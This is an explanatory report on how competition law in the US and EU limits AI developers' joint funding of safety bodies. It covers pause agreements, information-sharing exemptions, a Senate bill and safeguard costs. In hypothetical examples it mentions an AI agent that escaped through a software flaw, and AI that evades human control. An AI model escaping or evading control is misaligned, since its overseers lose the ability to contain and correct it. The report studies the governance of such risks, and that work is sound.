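Developers that jointly fund a safety body are making an agreement with their competitors, and competition law limits what such agreements can contain. The legal risk comes mostly from the information members exchange and from anything they agree to beyond sharing costs. Splitting the cost of an office, for example, is rarely a problem in itself.

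In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers, alleging that they had used their joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing the equipment. The carmakers settled that year without admitting wrongdoing.

### What American law forbids

The main American rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are so likely to do harm that courts condemn them without asking whether a particular one did any good. Lawyers call these agreements illegal per se. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

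Suppose the six developers in the earlier example fund an incident channel, and one reports how its agent escaped and how it repaired the fault. The report is technical and leaves every developer free to compete, so it would probably survive review under the rule of reason. If the developer adds that it will release the repaired model on 3 March, its rivals can plan their own launches and prices around that date. If all six then agree to release nothing until June, they have limited output, and a court could condemn the agreement as illegal per se. A court with little experience of such agreements might apply the rule of reason instead, but the developers could not count on that.

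Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. A society of American engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition was dangerous.

The way developers raise the money can also break the law. Felstead gives the example of developers that agree not to undercut one another so that all can afford safety research. This would be price fixing, as would an agreement to add a dollar a month to every subscription to cover the coordinating body's fees. Each developer has to decide alone how to recover its share.

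The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, and state attorneys general, customers and competitors can also sue under them. Private plaintiffs who win can usually collect three times their losses. A developer with the Justice Department's approval could therefore still face an expensive lawsuit.

### What European law forbids

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Price fixing and limits on output usually restrict competition by object, so the authorities do not have to prove harmful effects. An agreement that restricts competition is still allowed if it improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. The European Commission can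 fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors) explain how it applies these rules. They treat exchanges of future prices and output plans as especially serious, even when the information passes through a third party. Sharing release dates through an independent operator would therefore give developers little protection.

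The guidelines are more favourable to shared standards if any affected company can help write them, the procedure is open, adoption is voluntary, and access to the standard is on fair terms. A body that required its members to follow a testing standard would not meet the condition on voluntary adoption. This would not make the standard illegal, but the body's members would have to justify it under the general rules.

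A separate EU regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. The largest AI developers together would probably exceed this, depending on how the Commission defined the market. They could still do joint research, but they would have to assess its legality themselves or ask the Commission for informal guidance.

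### Seven kinds of cooperation

Felstead's November 2025 paper lists seven ways developers could cooperate on safety. He does not rate their risks separately, so the last column of the table combines his general comments with his analysis of particular kinds of conduct.

| Form of cooperation | What developers would do | Felstead's view of the American legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Run common tests on one another's models | Unlikely to be serious |
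| Incident sharing | Tell one another about failures and near misses | Unlikely to be serious |
| Information sharing | Exchange safety methods and measurements | Higher if it includes release dates or pricing plans |
| Pooling resources | Share computing power for safety work | Not assessed separately |
| Joint model development | Build models for use in safety tests | Unlikely to be serious |
| Standard-setting | Agree on technical standards for tests and governance | Rule of reason for qualifying standards bodies |
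| Pausing development | Stop work when a model crosses a danger threshold | From very low to considerable, depending on the design |

Pauses carry the most risk, and Felstead examines four pause designs that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. A developer that truly decides alone to pause is unlikely to break the law, because it has made no agreement. Developers that sign a contract to pause together run a considerable risk of per se condemnation. If a law requires them to pause, they can do so without violating competition law.

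In the remaining design, every developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. Felstead thinks this could amount to a limit on output, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work. Objective tests and an independent auditor would strengthen the argument for judging the agreement under the rule of reason.

A common fund that pays for evaluations can avoid most of the competition law problem by reporting each result and leaving every developer to decide what to do about its own model. But a developer could then continue with a model that had the same dangerous ability as a rival's.

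Felstead recommends two changes to legislation and two to the agencies' practice:

- Congress could amend the law on joint research to allow pauses that respond to defined dangers, last a limited time and are open to review.
- Congress could protect the sharing of information about AI risks, as it already does for cyber threats.
- The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with a safe harbour for AI safety work.
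- The Justice Department could encourage developers to ask for its opinion on specific plans.

He concedes that most safety cooperation may already be legal but argues that uncertainty about the law is enough on its own to deter it. This is plausible, but he relies mainly on developers' requests for clarity and gives no example of a project that a developer dropped on legal advice.

### Protection that already exists

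The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to exchange technical signs of cyber threats, and ways to defend against them, without breaking competition law. Details of the software flaw that the escaped agent used would probably qualify. A finding that a model gives dangerous biological advice probably would not, because the act covers threats to computer systems.

FS-ISAC relies on this law, which has already lapsed twice. Congress first renewed it in November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that the next extension, signed on 3 February, covered the earlier gaps retroactively. Companies that shared information during a gap therefore regained their protection, but they could not have known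 at the time that they would.

The latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035. A Senate vote to start debating its own version failed in July, and debate had not begun by early November. Federal News Network identifies Senator Rand Paul, who wants the renewal to address his free speech concerns, as the main obstacle to a longer extension.

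The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which has no expiry date, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of triple that amount, so a $20 million loss would lead to damages of $20 million rather than $60 million. The act covers joint testing and exchanges of research information, but not agreements that restrict how members market their products. It would therefore help developers that build a shared test but not those that agree to a pause.

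The act also covers standards bodies, but only those whose procedures are open, balance the different interests, and include a right of appeal. It protects the body, not the companies that take part. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have to give outsiders a real say to qualify, and its founders would still need to be careful about what they agreed among themselves.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. It can still sue after sending a favourable letter. Felstead suggests that developers may not have asked for a letter because they fear a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed.

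In December 2024, the agencies withdrew general guidelines they had published in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" for low-risk cooperation, such as joint research that at least three independent rivals could match. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in a newsletter, reports that in February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement but had not issued one by July. A narrower statement from 2014 still says that well-designed sharing of technical cyber threat information is unlikely to cause competition problems.

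### The bill in Congress

On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance about serious AI risks, including model theft, help with biological or cyber weapons, and AI that evades human control. "Assistance" includes staff, software and "other resources", so it might cover money paid into a common fund.

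The bill would also let companies agree to delay a model if they first told the Justice Department which danger they were responding to and what they planned to restrict, but they would not need the department's approval. Senator Adam Schiff's one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists what companies could do but omits joint delays, which are probably the bill's most controversial part. The public might not learn of a delay, because the notices would be exempt from disclosure.

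The bill has several safeguards. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit how it uses that information for other purposes. The exemption for sharing information would not cover price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. The attorney general could ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase AI risks overall.

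The bill would give companies a much better chance of winning a lawsuit, but they would still bear the cost of one because they would have to prove their case in court.

Supporters include Google, the health industry's cyber threat-sharing centre, and the advocacy group Encode AI. In a press release from Senator Adam Schiff (2026), Encode AI's Sunny Gandhi argues that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Such companies would still have commercial reasons to stay silent.

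It is unclear whether the exemption will become law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Bloomberg also reported in September that the legislation was part of that bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The bill was stuck in the Senate in November.

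### Whether developers need a waiver

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

Amodei and Lehane were mostly talking about different things. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) explains that Amodei wanted rivals to be able to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Lehane was talking about the safety talks already under way, which did not appear to include an agreement to slow down. Under the rules described above, Lehane is probably right about incident reports and shared tests, and Amodei is right that joint limits on pace carry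 a serious legal risk.

The Justice Department has given its position in spoken remarks, not formal guidance. In April Omeed Assefi, then acting head of its antitrust division, said the department was monitoring information sharing between AI companies but was open to "creative solutions" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, said the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidelines to cover AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, quotes him as saying that any leading developer with a concern could have a meeting but that none had asked for one.

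In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

Officials from both parties have been sceptical. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests because they could protect the companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

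Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a similar view in November, opposing a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance or quick answers to requests for review letters. One feared that a law written now would soon be out of date, whereas agencies can change guidance more easily. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not attach names to the answers, so readers cannot check the experts' interests. But the scepticism is more notable because business groups often welcome protection from lawsuits.

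Schnabel and Crane argue the opposite in Just Security, writing that fear of antitrust law is preventing American companies from working together against distillation. This seems too strong, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly sharing information about such attacks by April. Their argument is more convincing as a claim that the companies would share more if they had better legal protection.

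Private lawsuits are the best argument for going beyond official guidance, which judges may find persuasive but which cannot stop anyone from suing. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since acting alike is not enough.

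### How funders could exclude their rivals

A coordinating body can also harm competition by shutting other companies out. In the 1970s an executive of a company that made boiler safety devices held a senior position on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which wrote the code for boilers. He helped draft a question to the committee about a competitor's product, and the official reply suggested that the product was unsafe. His company's salespeople then showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it was a non-profit and gained nothing.

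An AI standards body could make the same mistake. Large developers that choose the tests could favour methods their own models pass easily, or take months to certify a new competitor. AI Central notes that helping to set a safety threshold gives a company influence over when its competitors can release their models. The newsletter does not show that any developer has abused this influence, but under the boiler case, a body can be liable even if only a few of its volunteers misuse their positions.

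Excluding non-payers helps a network collect its fees, but the more a company needs the network's services to compete, the greater the legal risk of excluding it. A $1 million fee for a newsletter would raise little concern, but the same fee for a certificate that every hospital required before buying an AI model could keep a start-up out of the market.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The coordinating body can reduce most of these risks through its own rules. The table gives invented estimates of what six safeguards would add each year to the cost of the hypothetical $1.8 million incident channel, assuming it also certifies ten models.

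| Safeguard | How it lowers the risk | Added cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent operator | Rivals do not handle one another's reports or control the staff | $150,000 for five outside directors at $30,000 each |
| Anonymised reports | Members do not learn whose model failed or when it will be released | $15,000 for an extra hour's check on 100 reports |
| Written limits on subjects | A lawyer can stop talk of prices, launches or customers | $58,000 for 24 meetings, at four hours each and $600 an hour |
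| Open membership | Companies can join if they meet published conditions | $50,000 to vet ten applicants |
| Affordable fees | Small rivals are not priced out | $200,000 if ten small members pay $10,000 each but cost $30,000 to serve |
| No member control over certification | Rivals cannot block one another's products | $160,000 for outside experts and two appeals |
| Total | | $633,000 |

The safeguards would raise the budget by about 35%, or roughly $105,000 for each of the six large members. Subsidising small companies would cost more than three times as much as having a lawyer at every meeting. A channel that did not certify models would cost $160,000 less.

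Open membership is the hardest safeguard to reconcile with secrecy, because each new member makes a leak of confidential reports more likely. The body could let anyone help write standards but give confidential alerts only to companies that pass a security check. The check should be no stricter for newcomers than for founders. If an alert described a danger to the public, the body could send outsiders a short version that included the fix but not the details of the attack.

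Members would also have their own costs, because they should keep confidential reports away from staff who set prices or plan releases. A company with thousands of employees can do this easily. At a start-up with twelve, the person who reads the reports may also choose the launch date, so the operator might have to send the start-up only the repair instructions.

Once the members had written these rules, they could ask the Justice Department for a review letter on them. If the request took 200 hours of legal work at $600 an hour, it would cost $120,000. The department publishes its letters, so other networks could copy the approved design without paying for the legal work.
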